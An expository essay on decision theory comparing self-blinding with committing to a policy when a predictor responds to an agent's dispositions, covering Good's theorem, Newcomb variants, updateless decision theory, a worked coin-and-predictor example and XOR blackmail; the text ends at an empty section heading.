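# What an agent loses by hiding information from itself instead of committing to a policy

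## Why an agent might refuse free information

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, usually treats free information as worth having. An agent that learns a relevant fact can use it where it helps and ignore it where it doesn't, so the agent should do no worse on average. But learning the fact may leave the agent worse off when someone else predicts how the agent will act and treats the agent accordingly.

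An agent in that position can protect itself either by staying ignorant or by learning the fact and keeping to a plan it adopted earlier. If it stays ignorant, it also can't use the fact in other decisions where it would have been useful. Comparing the two remedies requires some standard theory, starting with why free information normally helps.

### The value of information

The *expected utility* of an action is the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. Most examples in this literature measure value in dollars and count every dollar as equally valuable, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

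The *value of information* is the rise in expected payoff from choosing after an observation instead of before it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with a $1 bet on the racehorse Red Rum, which brings a $1 profit if the horse wins. Say the agent puts the chance of a win at 55%. Betting is then worth 0.55 − 0.45 = $0.10 on average and not betting is worth nothing, so the agent bets. Now a tipster offers a free forecast. The agent thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that Red Rum wins 80% of the time after a forecast of a win and 30% of the time after a forecast of a loss, which averages out at 55%. The bet is worth $0.60 after a forecast of a win and −$0.40 after a forecast of a loss, so the agent bets only if the tipster forecasts a win. Before hearing the forecast, an agent that plans to use it therefore expects half of $0.60, or $0.30.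 This is $0.20 more than it expects from betting without the forecast, so the value of the information is $0.20.

An *observation*, written o, is a fact the agent could learn before it acts. Here it is the tipster's forecast. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of o. The bettor has four policies. Betting only when the tipster forecasts a win is worth $0.30, always betting is worth $0.10, never betting is worth nothing, and betting only when the tipster forecasts a loss is worth −$0.20. Always betting and never betting are *constant policies* because they assign the same action to every value of o. An agent that never hears the tip can follow only those two.

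### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. In other words, an agent that maximizes utility can expect its decisions to be at least as good with more information (Pruss 2026, *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*).

As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and knows many other things about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, the horse's chance given the jockey alone and its chance given all the evidence are both correct, because each states what that evidence supports. The puzzle is why the bettor should use the chance based on all the evidence. Good replied that a bettor who does so can expect to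 do better. Frank Ramsey had reached a version of this answer earlier in a note he never published, as had Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper and Leonard Savage in 1954.

The proof takes a few lines. Write P(o) for the probability that the observation takes the value o, and EU(a | o) for the expected utility of action a once the agent knows o. An agent that acts without looking has to pick one action for every value of o, and the best it can do is

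max over a of [ Σ over o of P(o) × EU(a | o) ].

An agent that looks first picks the best action for each value separately. Beforehand, it can expect

Σ over o of [ P(o) × max over a of EU(a | o) ].

Let a* be the action that the uninformed agent would choose. For any particular o, the best action given o is at least as good as a*, because a* was one of the candidates. Multiply both sides by P(o), add up over all the values of o, and the theorem follows: the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums. The two are equal only if some single action is best whatever the agent would have seen. Ahmed and Salow compare it to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. If it picks the best regime for Alabama in Alabama and the best for Alaska in Alaska, total income can't come out lower than under any one national regime. (They go on to defend a more cautious principle,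 about making one's act depend on a fact instead of learning it.)

### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the same proof and lists the conditions it needs. One is that looking must not disturb what the agent is looking at. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, although lighting it used it up. The agent must also be certain that it will respond properly to what it learns. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent with doubts about how it will revise its beliefs can have good reason to turn down free, relevant information.

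Good's theorem also fails in odder cases. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography after seeing a plot summary that reveals the villain. Ahmed and Salow describe a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns only that it points somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the glance favors "even" although 53 is odd. When the true number is even, the glance favors "odd". Anyone who bets on odd or even by what they see will therefore lose every time. It is disputable whether perception works quite like this, but Good's proof requires that it doesn't.

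None of these cases needs a *predictor*, meaning a person or system whose treatment of the agent depends on how it expects the agent to act. With a predictor present, a different condition fails, namely that how the agent would respond to the information makes no difference to the outcome. This condition is what allows both formulas in the proof to use the same weights P(o). It holds in a horse race, because Red Rum's speed doesn't depend on whether a bettor would act on a tip. But if a predictor arranges what there is to see according to what it expects the agent to do on seeing it, an agent that looks and an agent that doesn't may face quite different probabilities for the same observation. The last step of the proof, which adds everything up with common weights, is then invalid. The looking itself need not cause anything, since the predictor acts beforehand on its forecast.

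### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The standard case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) presents the usual version. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

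*Evidential decision theory* ranks each action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it, and it counts the action as evidence even about things the action does not cause. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.

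*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by their effects and holds fixed whatever the agent can no longer influence, which here includes whether the money is in the box. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever probability the agent gives to the money being there, so the causal agent takes both.

Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai and others developed on the forum LessWrong, an agent finds the policy that would have seemed best before it learned anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, even if both boxes are transparent. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from academic philosophy, is similar. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life, before anyone made any predictions.

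Philosophers still disagree about which of these is right. Schwarz argues against the updateless family in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* by imagining a demon who puts the million in the opaque box only for agents who would have taken two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. The habitual one-boxer then gets $1,000 and the habitual two-boxer gets $1,001,000. So it isn't obvious that a general disposition to take one box earns more, unless one knows which kind of predictor is more common. A reader replied under Schwarz's post that people who reward trustworthiness are far more common than vengeful demons, which seems fair about ordinary life. The objection is much weaker for an agent that already knows which predictor it will meet.

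### Wanting now what one will not want later

An evidential agent takes only one box in the standard Newcomb problem, but Schwarz notes that it takes both when both boxes are transparent. Once it can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there, so it takes the extra $1,000 as well. If asked beforehand, the same agent would have much preferred to be the sort that leaves the $1,000 behind.

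This is a case of *dynamic inconsistency*, which the LessWrong Wiki defines as a disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the later self should do. Its example is a person who decides on Tuesday not to drink any whisky before the weekend, then buys a bottle on Wednesday and drinks it at once. That person gives in to temptation, whereas the evidential agent wants money both before and after it looks, calculates correctly both times, and changes its choice only because its information has changed.

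Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, counts this against the evidential theory, arguing that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Standard evidential decision theory breaks that rule, but standard causal decision theory does not. Causal agents face a related difficulty if they hear about the game early enough. Before the predictor has filled the box, a causal agent would bind itself to take only one box, because doing so would cause the million to be there. If it hasn't bound itself by the time the box is filled, it takes both.

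### Paying a dollar not to look

Isaacs and Levinstein's "Optional Newcomb" describes a case in which the evidential agent's inconsistency costs it money. The boxes are the same as before. At the first stage, the experimenters announce that they will reveal whether the opaque box holds the money unless the agent pays them $1. At the second stage, the agent takes one box or both. The predictor reliably foresees both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

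Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory at both stages and knows that it will. It can then predict that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because $1,000 beats nothing if the box is empty and $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000 if it is full. The predictor has very probably foreseen this, so the box is very probably empty. If the agent doesn't look, it faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and very probably finds the million. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent's expected payoff is $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't.

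| Opaque box | Payoff if the agent looks and takes both | Probability if it looks | Payoff if it doesn't look and takes one | Probability if it doesn't look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $1,001,000 | 1% | $1,000,000 | 99% |
| Empty | $1,000 | 99% | $0 | 1% |
| Expected payoff | $11,000 | | $990,000, less the $1 fee | |

In each row, the agent that looked does better by $1,000, as Good's proof would lead us to expect. It still ends up $978,999 behind overall because the probabilities of the rows are swapped. By its own calculation, the agent would pay up to $979,000 not to look.

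Skyrms had used an earlier form of the case, in which the evidential agent declines a free peek, to show that Good's theorem fails under evidential decision theory. According to Schwarz, the theorem holds under that theory only if each observation is as probable given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent acts without looking. That condition fails here because an empty box is likely if the agent looks and unlikely if it doesn't. Schwarz also points out that applying Good's formula anyway gives an absurd result. An agent that is sure it will decline the peek and take one box is nearly sure that the box is full, and with that confidence in the formula, looking appears to be worth almost $1,001,000.

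In Optional Newcomb, the agent pays a dollar to stop itself from making a later choice that it now foresees and disapproves of. Isaacs and Levinstein say it would rather look for free and commit its later self to taking one box no matter what, but in their story it lacks that option. They agree with David Lewis's charge that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational", but they rest the charge on a different case. In that case, a prisoner sees a red light that probably means his captors will torture him, and he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it will show red in any later round. An evidential agent pays because rigging the light makes red a weaker sign of torture, even though the payment doesn't change what will happen to him and no later decision depends on it.

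A causal agent would not pay the dollar. It takes both boxes whether or not it has looked, so a peek is worth nothing to it. But causal agents can still have reason to refuse free information in other cases. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, provided that the information is free and only tells the agent about the state of the world. Schwarz finds the argument too quick and offers a counterexample. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to check the weather through a window, and otherwise $2 in a white box. The other box is empty. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't check, it takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If it does check, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black box, worth only $0.50 by its earlier estimate, so it prefers not to check. The loss comes from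 the act of looking rather than from how the agent responds to the weather, so the example is further from Good's intended setting than Optional Newcomb is.

### Three courses open to the agent

An agent that expects to meet a predictor and could learn an observation before acting has three options. One is *looking unbound*, which means learning the observation and then doing whatever seems best at that moment. In Optional Newcomb, this option is worth $11,000 to an evidential agent. Good's theorem supports looking unbound wherever the theorem's conditions hold.

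*Self-blinding* means arranging not to learn the observation, or to forget it, before acting. Paying the experimenters their dollar is self-blinding. The agent still chooses freely, but it can't make its choice depend on the observation, so it can follow only constant policies.

*Commitment* means binding oneself to a policy before the observation arrives and before any prediction is made. Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton: when the time comes, it no longer weighs anything up and just carries out the plan. An agent that had bound itself in this way to take one box, and whose predictor took account of the fact, could look into the opaque box for free and still expect $990,000. (In the unlucky 1% of cases it would see an empty box and have to take it.)

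The timing in this definition matters because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by the first stage of Optional Newcomb. A causal agent would see no point in binding itself then, though an evidential agent would be glad to. Before the prediction, both would see a reason to commit, and Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent able to commit to one box at that point should do so. An agent can also commit to a policy that isn't constant. For example, the bettor could bind itself to backing Red Rum only if the forecast is a win.

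## Compare the policies that blinding and commitment leave open

A blind agent can follow only constant policies, because it cannot tell one case from another. A committed agent can bind itself to any policy, including any constant one, so it can do whatever a blind agent does and can also choose a better policy when no constant one is best. This is the central argument for preferring commitment to self-blinding.

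In symbols, write Π for the set of all policies, C for the set of constant ones, and V(π) for what an agent with policy π can expect to earn, reckoned before it learns anything. Since C is part of Π,

max over π in C of V(π) ≤ max over π in Π of V(π).

C is usually a small part of Π. With k actions and m possible observations, there are k^m policies, and only k of them are constant. If Red Rum's tipster could give ten different forecasts instead of two, the bettor would have 1,024 policies instead of four, but still only two constant ones.

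By the same reasoning, looking at o without first committing to a policy can't be worth more than the best commitment. The uncommitted agent will take some particular action for each value of o, and this list of actions is itself a policy that the agent could have committed to. Looking without committing can be better or worse than blinding. The bettor does better by looking ($0.30 against $0.10), while the evidential agent in Optional Newcomb does far worse.

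"At least as good" allows for ties. In Optional Newcomb, committing to take one box whatever it turns out to hold is a constant policy. An agent that pays a dollar not to look ends up following the same policy, so it loses only the dollar compared with committing.

### Making an act depend on an answer

Ahmed and Salow's principle of Conditionality is the closest published statement of this argument. Under this principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question if it can do so without giving anything up. In their example, an agent is about to bet on heads (H) or tails (T). If it can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, its menu grows from {H, T} to {HH, HT, TH, TT}, where the first letter is the bet if it rains and the second is the bet if it doesn't. The new menu includes the old one, because HH is a bet on heads and TT is a bet on tails.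 Picking the best of the four therefore can't be worse, by the agent's own estimate beforehand, than picking the best of the original two.

The agent can make its act depend on whether it rains without finding out whether it rains. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that places the bet and can detect what the coin is made of, which the agent can't. The agent can program the computer to bet differently depending on the metal, and may never learn which metal it was. They therefore advise making the act depend on the relevant fact. Looking before acting is good advice only where it does this.

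The proof uses the fact that the maximum of a function over a finite set is at least its maximum over any subset. Applying this to an agent's preferences requires another assumption, which Ahmed and Salow call Representability. Under this assumption, the agent never strictly prefers each of two acts to the other, and if it likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, it likes a at least as much as c. If there are countably many acts, these conditions are enough to assign each act a number so that the agent always prefers the act with the higher number. The numbers needn't be expected utilities. Some theorists reject even Representability because they think certain options can't be compared, but many of them can still accept Conditionality. They only have to agree that an option not worth choosing from a small set doesn't become worth choosing when more options are added.

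Good's theorem requires much more. Its proof finds the best action for each observation separately and then adds up the results. This makes sense only if what the agent could win in one case doesn't affect how it ranks its options in another. Many people's preferences don't meet this condition. Ahmed and Salow use the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and the gambles pay as follows, in millions of dollars.

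| Number drawn | Gamble a1 | Gamble a2 | Gamble a3 | Gamble a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer a1 to a2, but a4 to a3. They will run a small extra risk for the five million when they will probably win nothing anyway, but not when it means giving up a guaranteed million. Suppose such a person can learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two gambles in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, a1 is identical to a3, and a2 to a4, so the person must rank both pairs the same way. In at least one of the pairs, they will then be willing to take the gamble they rejected beforehand, so they would rather not find out before choosing from that pair.

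Conditionality holds in the example. Letting the choice between a1 and a2 depend on whether the number is above 11 gives four conditional gambles, but a1 and a2 pay the same above 11, so only the original two are distinct. The example instead violates an assumption that Ahmed and Salow call Equivalence, which says that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing beforehand how the act will depend on it. In this report's terms, Equivalence assumes that looking unbound is as good as commitment. A person with Allais preferences violates it even when no predictor is involved.

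Agents that guard against the worst case can also prefer not to receive information. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) discusses an agent that has to guess one quantity after observing another and knows only that the true probabilities lie in a given set. The agent can choose a complete rule from observations to guesses in advance, to minimize its worst expected loss, or it can wait for the observation and minimize the worst expected loss from there. An agent that waits may be willing to pay a small sum not to be told the observation. The paper treats ignoring the observation and choosing a complete rule as both reasonable, and prefers either to waiting. The subset argument still applies when V is a worst case instead of an average. Ignoring the observation is one of the complete rules, so the best complete rule can't have a higher worst expected loss.

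### When others respond to the policy

A predictor makes V harder to work out. Ahmed and Salow treat an act as assigning a prize to each way the world might be, and the prize in one case doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in another. But a predictor may pay the agent after one observation because of what it expects the agent to do after a different one. So one has to value the policy as a whole, including everybody's response to it, rather than value its actions one at a time.

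*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does this for a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The value of the policy is therefore

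V(p) = 10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p increases V if 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, that is, if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. With a perfect predictor, always taking one box is worth $10 and always taking both is worth $1. With a predictor that guesses at random, those values are $5 and $6. The learning agent in the paper evaluates policies this way, and it consistently found the best one both above and below 55% accuracy.

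Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the general case with a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of everyone whose behavior depends on it. The function can describe a predictor, or a twin who reasons much as the agent does. Given this function, each policy has a definite expected payoff. This comparison measures a policy by the expected payoff of an agent that has it, calculated before any prediction. The measure needs to be explicit because, as Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining what performing well means.

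The subset argument still holds when V is defined on whole policies, because it doesn't depend on how V assigns values to them. But it also requires that acting blind be worth the same as looking and then following the matching constant policy. This condition is met if a predictor responds only to what the agent will do, since a blind agent that shares and a sighted agent committed to sharing regardless will act the same way. If others treat the two agents differently, the argument fails. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for being blind may receive a payoff that no policy in the list provides. Similarly, the comparison with looking unbound requires that others treat a policy the same whether the agent has bound itself to it or merely follows it.

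Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the updateless approach, allows for much the same exception in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He says an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn freely, but replies that it must still decide in advance which facts its actions may depend on, and that agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. This does limit what the subset argument proves, because the best commitment is best only by the agent's own beliefs when it commits. If those beliefs are bad enough, the agent may wish it had done something else.

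### The same comparison in games

Economists have studied a similar choice with strategic people in the predictor's place. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) describes a chief operations officer who must decide whether to close a branch. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and she earns 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Only the branch manager knows whether it is viable. He wants to invest in new equipment if and only if it is viable, but he cares more about keeping the branch open. If she watches his investment directly, he will invest even if the branch isn't viable, to make it look viable. She then learns nothing, keeps the branch open, and is right 2/3 of the time.

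She does better if a middle manager stands between her and the branch and reports "fine" whenever the branch invests and "bad" half of the time when it doesn't. The manager of a failing branch then has no reason to pretend, because he is reported only half the time if he doesn't invest. She closes the branch when she hears "bad" and is right with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. She could have reached the same 5/6 by watching the investment directly and committing to close half of the time when the branch doesn't invest.

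Whitmeyer proves that commitment can match any payoff from hiding information in this way. No matter how she filters what she sees, each message from the manager leads to some distribution over her actions, and she could have committed to that distribution. He also proves that hiding does as well as commitment if she has only two actions and cares about the manager's message only for what it reveals. With more actions, hiding can do worse. In one of his games, with three types of sender and three actions, the best commitment is worth about 1.39 to the receiver and the best way of hiding about 1.29. The commitment sometimes requires her to take an action worth 13/24 when she knows that another would be worth 1. Hiding can't reproduce this, because a receiver who isn't bound will take the better action.

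In the same game, free public information that arrives before play lowers the hiding receiver's expected payoff from about 1.29 to 1.28 but leaves the committed receiver's at 1.39. Whitmeyer proves that such information never hurts a receiver who can commit.

Forgetting can have the same effect as blinding, since an agent that forgets whether something has happened can't act on it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes an investment bot called Bobble and a customer, Alice, who begins with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over has to treat both stages alike. It cooperates because cheating would be too likely to happen during the trial. Knowing this, Alice invests. A Bobble with a perfect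 memory would cooperate during the trial and cheat afterwards, so Alice doesn't invest and both end up worse off. They could do as well as they do with the forgetful Bobble if Bobble kept its memory and committed to cooperating throughout, provided Alice knew about the commitment and believed it.

With a single player, Berker and colleagues prove that perfect recall never lowers the value of the optimal strategy, because the player can always ignore what it remembers. But an agent that decides one step at a time may not find that strategy. In one of their examples, a player with perfect recall can settle on a plan worth almost nothing when a plan worth 1 is available. The player avoids a good first move because it expects to make a bad second move, and it never corrects the second move because it never reaches it. An agent that commits to a whole policy compares the two plans directly and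 takes the better one.

Information can also hurt a player in other games because opponents adapt to it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that a player may prefer less information even when the game has a single equilibrium both before and after the change, so the harm doesn't come from the players happening to land on a worse equilibrium. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a player can pay for a chance to learn the opponent's move. A little of this information helps the player, but when it gets too cheap, the opponent switches to a safer strategy and the player earns less than if the information had never been on sale. According to the paper, the player can avoid this loss by not having the information or by committing to ignore it. Either works in that game because the player wants to act as if uninformed.

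### The coin case

Blinding falls short when the best policy is not constant. A small example shows by how much. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the observation o is the result. The agent may then *share*, which costs it $40 however the coin landed, or refuse, which costs nothing. Before the toss, a perfect predictor works out what the agent would do on tails. The predictor pays the agent $100 if the coin lands heads and it predicted that the agent would share on tails, and otherwise nothing. The payment arrives only after the agent has acted, so it can't reveal the result beforehand.

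| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff | Open to a blind agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Share on both | $100 − $40 = $60 | −$40 | $10 | Yes |
| Share only on tails | $100 | −$40 | $30 | No |
| Share only on heads | −$40 | $0 | −$20 | No |

Suppose an evidential agent looks at the coin without having committed to a policy. If it sees tails, it knows that no payment is coming and that sharing would cost it $40, so it refuses. If it sees heads, it knows that it would have refused on tails and that the predictor foresaw this, so it again has nothing to gain by sharing and refuses. It earns $0 in both cases.

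If the same agent blinds itself, it does better by sharing. A blind agent that shares would have shared on tails too, and the predictor is never wrong, so sharing proves that the agent will get the $100 if the coin landed heads. Sharing is worth 0.5 × $100 − $40 = $10 and refusing is worth $0, so self-blinding gains the agent $10.

The agent gains $30 if it commits to sharing only on tails. The predictor still pays on heads, because it predicts only what the agent does on tails, and the agent pays its $40 half as often. The *direct loss* is how much less the agent earns within the predicted decision by blinding itself than by making the best commitment, which here is $30 − $10 = $20. All of it comes from sharing on heads, which costs $40 half of the time and doesn't affect what the predictor pays. Randomizing doesn't help the blind agent. If it shares with probability p and the predictor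 expects this, it earns $10 × p, which is highest when it always shares.

The table also shows why each policy's value must be calculated separately. Blind sharing pays $60 on heads and −$40 on tails, and refusing pays $0 on both. Combining the $0 for refusing on heads with the −$40 for sharing on tails would give "refuse on heads, share on tails" a value of −$20. But that policy is worth $30, because the decision to share on tails brings in $100 on heads.

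Whitmeyer's two-action result covers games in which the receiver cares about the other party's message only for what it reveals. The coin case falls outside it because the predictor's response is itself worth up to $100 to the agent. Hiding can therefore do worse than commitment there, even though the agent has only two actions. A closer parallel is a firm that Whitmeyer describes, whose workers are more productive if they are better educated. The firm would gain from committing to hire only well-educated applicants, because more people would then get an education. Once someone has applied, however, the firm prefers to hire them whatever their education. No filter on what the firm sees would make it reject less-educated applicants, so it needs a commitment.

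The $20 figure also depends on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it is right about the agent's action on tails with probability α, whatever the agent's policy. Sharing only on tails is then worth $50α − $20, sharing on both is worth $50α − $40, and refusing on both is worth $50(1 − α). A commitment to share on tails beats refusing if the predictor is right more than 70% of the time, but blind sharing beats refusing only above 90%. At 80%, a blind agent does best by refusing, which is worth $10, while the commitment is worth $20, so the direct loss is $10. The loss falls to zero at 70%. Below that, the best policy is to refuse on both, which a blind agent can also do.

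### Why blinding does not help a causal agent

So far the blind agent has picked the best constant policy, but it still chooses at the moment of acting and may pick a different one. A causal agent does pick a different one, because it holds fixed whatever its act doesn't cause. Sjölander's main example is a genetic lesion that makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. Making someone smoke doesn't give them the lesion. The prediction in the coin case is like the lesion, because it already exists when the agent acts and sharing doesn't change it.

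Suppose a blind causal agent assigns probability q to the predictor having expected it to share on tails. Its expected payoff is $50q − $40 if it shares and $50q if it refuses. Refusing is better by $40 whatever q is, so the agent refuses. The predictor has foreseen this and pays nothing, so the agent earns $0, the same as it would have earned by looking.

Commitment works for this agent if it comes before the prediction. If the agent binds itself then to share only on tails, the predictor will expect it to do so. The agent can therefore count the whole $50 average gain on heads against an average cost of $20 on tails, and it commits for an expected $30. After the prediction, it would count only the $20 cost and decline to commit. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that this sort of conflict is general. A causal agent may prefer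 that its later self not use causal theory, and if it knows that its later self will use it anyway, it may have reason to turn down free observations. Maher contrasts this with the position of an agent that can control its future choices.

How early an agent must commit depends on how the predictor works. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses "updateless" for the theory that results when an agent chooses its policy as soon as it is born. A causal agent that did this would commit to sharing on tails, if the prediction came later and took the commitment into account. But Cooper and colleagues point out that a predictor might base its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment made during the agent's life can then affect the prediction, so a causal agent will see no reason to make one.

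A causal agent can do well without binding itself if it considers that it might be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. Cooper and colleagues study the suggestion that an agent facing a predictor should take this possibility seriously. Suppose the predictor in the coin case runs such a simulation, and a blind causal agent thinks it equally likely that it is the simulation or the real agent. Sharing is worth $50 on average if the agent is the simulation, because it causes the predictor to expect sharing, and costs $40 if the agent is real. Sharing is therefore worth 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $40 = $5 more than refusing, so the agent shares.

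But an agent that reasons like this doesn't need to blind itself. Suppose the predictor only simulates the agent seeing tails, and the agent looks and sees tails. It may be a simulation before a toss that will land heads, a simulation before a toss that will land tails, or the real agent after a toss of tails. If it gives each a probability of one third, sharing is worth a third of $100 less a third of $40, or $20 more than refusing, so it shares. If it sees heads, it must be real, so it refuses. It therefore follows the $30 policy without blinding itself or making a commitment. It may not be justified in believing that it could be a simulation, though, especially if the predictor only studies its past behavior. Cooper and colleagues also show that in some problems where a small change in the agent's policy abruptly changes others' behavior, no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always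 lead a causal agent to the best policy.

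## Sort the decisions in which using the information is harmless

In the coin case, blinding costs the agent $20 because it can't share on tails and refuse on heads. To find a policy like that, an agent has to work out which of its actions affect how others treat it.

### Test one action at a time

An agent *conditions* on an observation when it lets an action depend on it. This is *harmless conditioning* if it doesn't worsen anyone's response to the agent. To test for it, take one decision and one value of the observation, and change the action that the policy assigns there. If the predictor would respond exactly as before, whatever the agent does everywhere else, the agent can choose that action on its own merits. (The test is slightly too strict, since an action also fails if changing it would make the predictor treat the agent better.)

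In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call a pairing of one observation with one action a *policy-point*. Testing each point separately matters because part of a decision can be harmless when the rest isn't. If several points pass, the agent can change them all together, because it could change them one at a time without altering the predictor's response at any step.

In the coin case, let t be 1 if the agent shares on tails and 0 if it refuses, and let h be the same for heads. Sharing on tails gains the agent $30 on average and sharing on heads loses it $20, so the value of a policy is

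V = 30t − 20h.

The action on heads passes the test because changing h never affects the payment. The action on tails fails because changing t does.

The agent needs to run this test before it looks. Once it has seen tails, refusing seems harmless because the predictor can no longer affect its payoff. What it would have done on tails matters only if the coin lands heads. The Arbital entry *Updateless decision theories* describes this as the kind of problem updateless theories are meant to handle, since the payoff can depend on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives.

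An agent doesn't need to commit in advance on decisions that pass the test. If it sees heads, it will refuse anyway, because refusing is better for it then. It only has to commit to sharing on tails.

### Add the side decisions

Seeing the coin may also help the agent in other decisions. The *predicted decision* is the one the predictor responds to. A *side decision* is any other decision in which the same observation is useful and to which no predictor responds. Suppose a bookmaker who predicts nothing offers the agent a bet on the coin after the toss. The agent names a side, then wins $2 if it is right and loses $2 if it is wrong. A blind agent breaks even on average, while an agent that has seen the coin can use what it saw to win $2 for certain, a gain of $2.

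Now let π₀ be the agent's policy in the predicted decision and πᵢ its policy in side decision i. Write V₀(π₀) for the expected payoff of the predicted decision, including the predictor's response, and uᵢ(a, o) for what action a is worth in side decision i when the observation is o. If the payoffs simply add up, the whole policy is worth

V(π) = V₀(π₀) + Σ over i of Σ over o of [ P(o) × uᵢ(πᵢ(o), o) ].

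Each term depends on a different action, so the agent can maximize them separately:

max V = max over π₀ of V₀(π₀) + Σ over i of Σ over o of [ P(o) × max over a of uᵢ(a, o) ].

In every side decision, then, the best commitment is to look at the observation and take the best action given it. The last part of the formula is what Good's informed agent expects to earn. His argument fails in the predicted decision but holds in all the others. With one $2 bet added to the coin case, the best commitment is to share only on tails and bet on the side that came up, which is worth $30 + $2 = $32. A blind agent gets $10 from sharing and nothing from the bet.

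Maximizing the terms separately also saves a lot of computation. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the opening post in a series on computing updateless policies, shows how quickly the number of policies grows. An agent might choose between two actions at each of ten steps and get a yes-or-no observation between steps. It could have to act after any of 1,023 histories, so it has 2^1023 policies, far too many to compare. If the payoffs of its actions added up, it could find the best policy with 1,023 comparisons between two actions.

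The formula must be corrected when the predictor influences what the agent sees, because P(o) then depends on π₀. The usual best response is still right in each side decision, since it is best for each o regardless of how likely o is. But when choosing π₀, the agent should also count the utility it would get from the side decisions under the observations that π₀ makes likely.

A puzzle called XOR blackmail has a predictor of this kind. In the version in *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. A very reliable predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on getting the letter, but not both. An evidential owner who reads the letter pays, because paying is then a sign that there are no termites. Owners who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average,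 while owners who would refuse get it 1% of the time and lose $100. Paying in response to the letter fails the test because the owner's readiness to pay affects whether the letter comes.

An owner could avoid paying by having someone destroy such letters before he sees them. But if he is committed to refusing, he will get a letter only if he has termites, so it is worth seeing. Calling an exterminator when a letter arrives passes the test, since the predictor responds only to whether the owner would pay. If calling early would save $2,000, and there is a 1% chance of saving that much, an owner who has his letters destroyed loses $20 on average.

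### Decisions that only look separate

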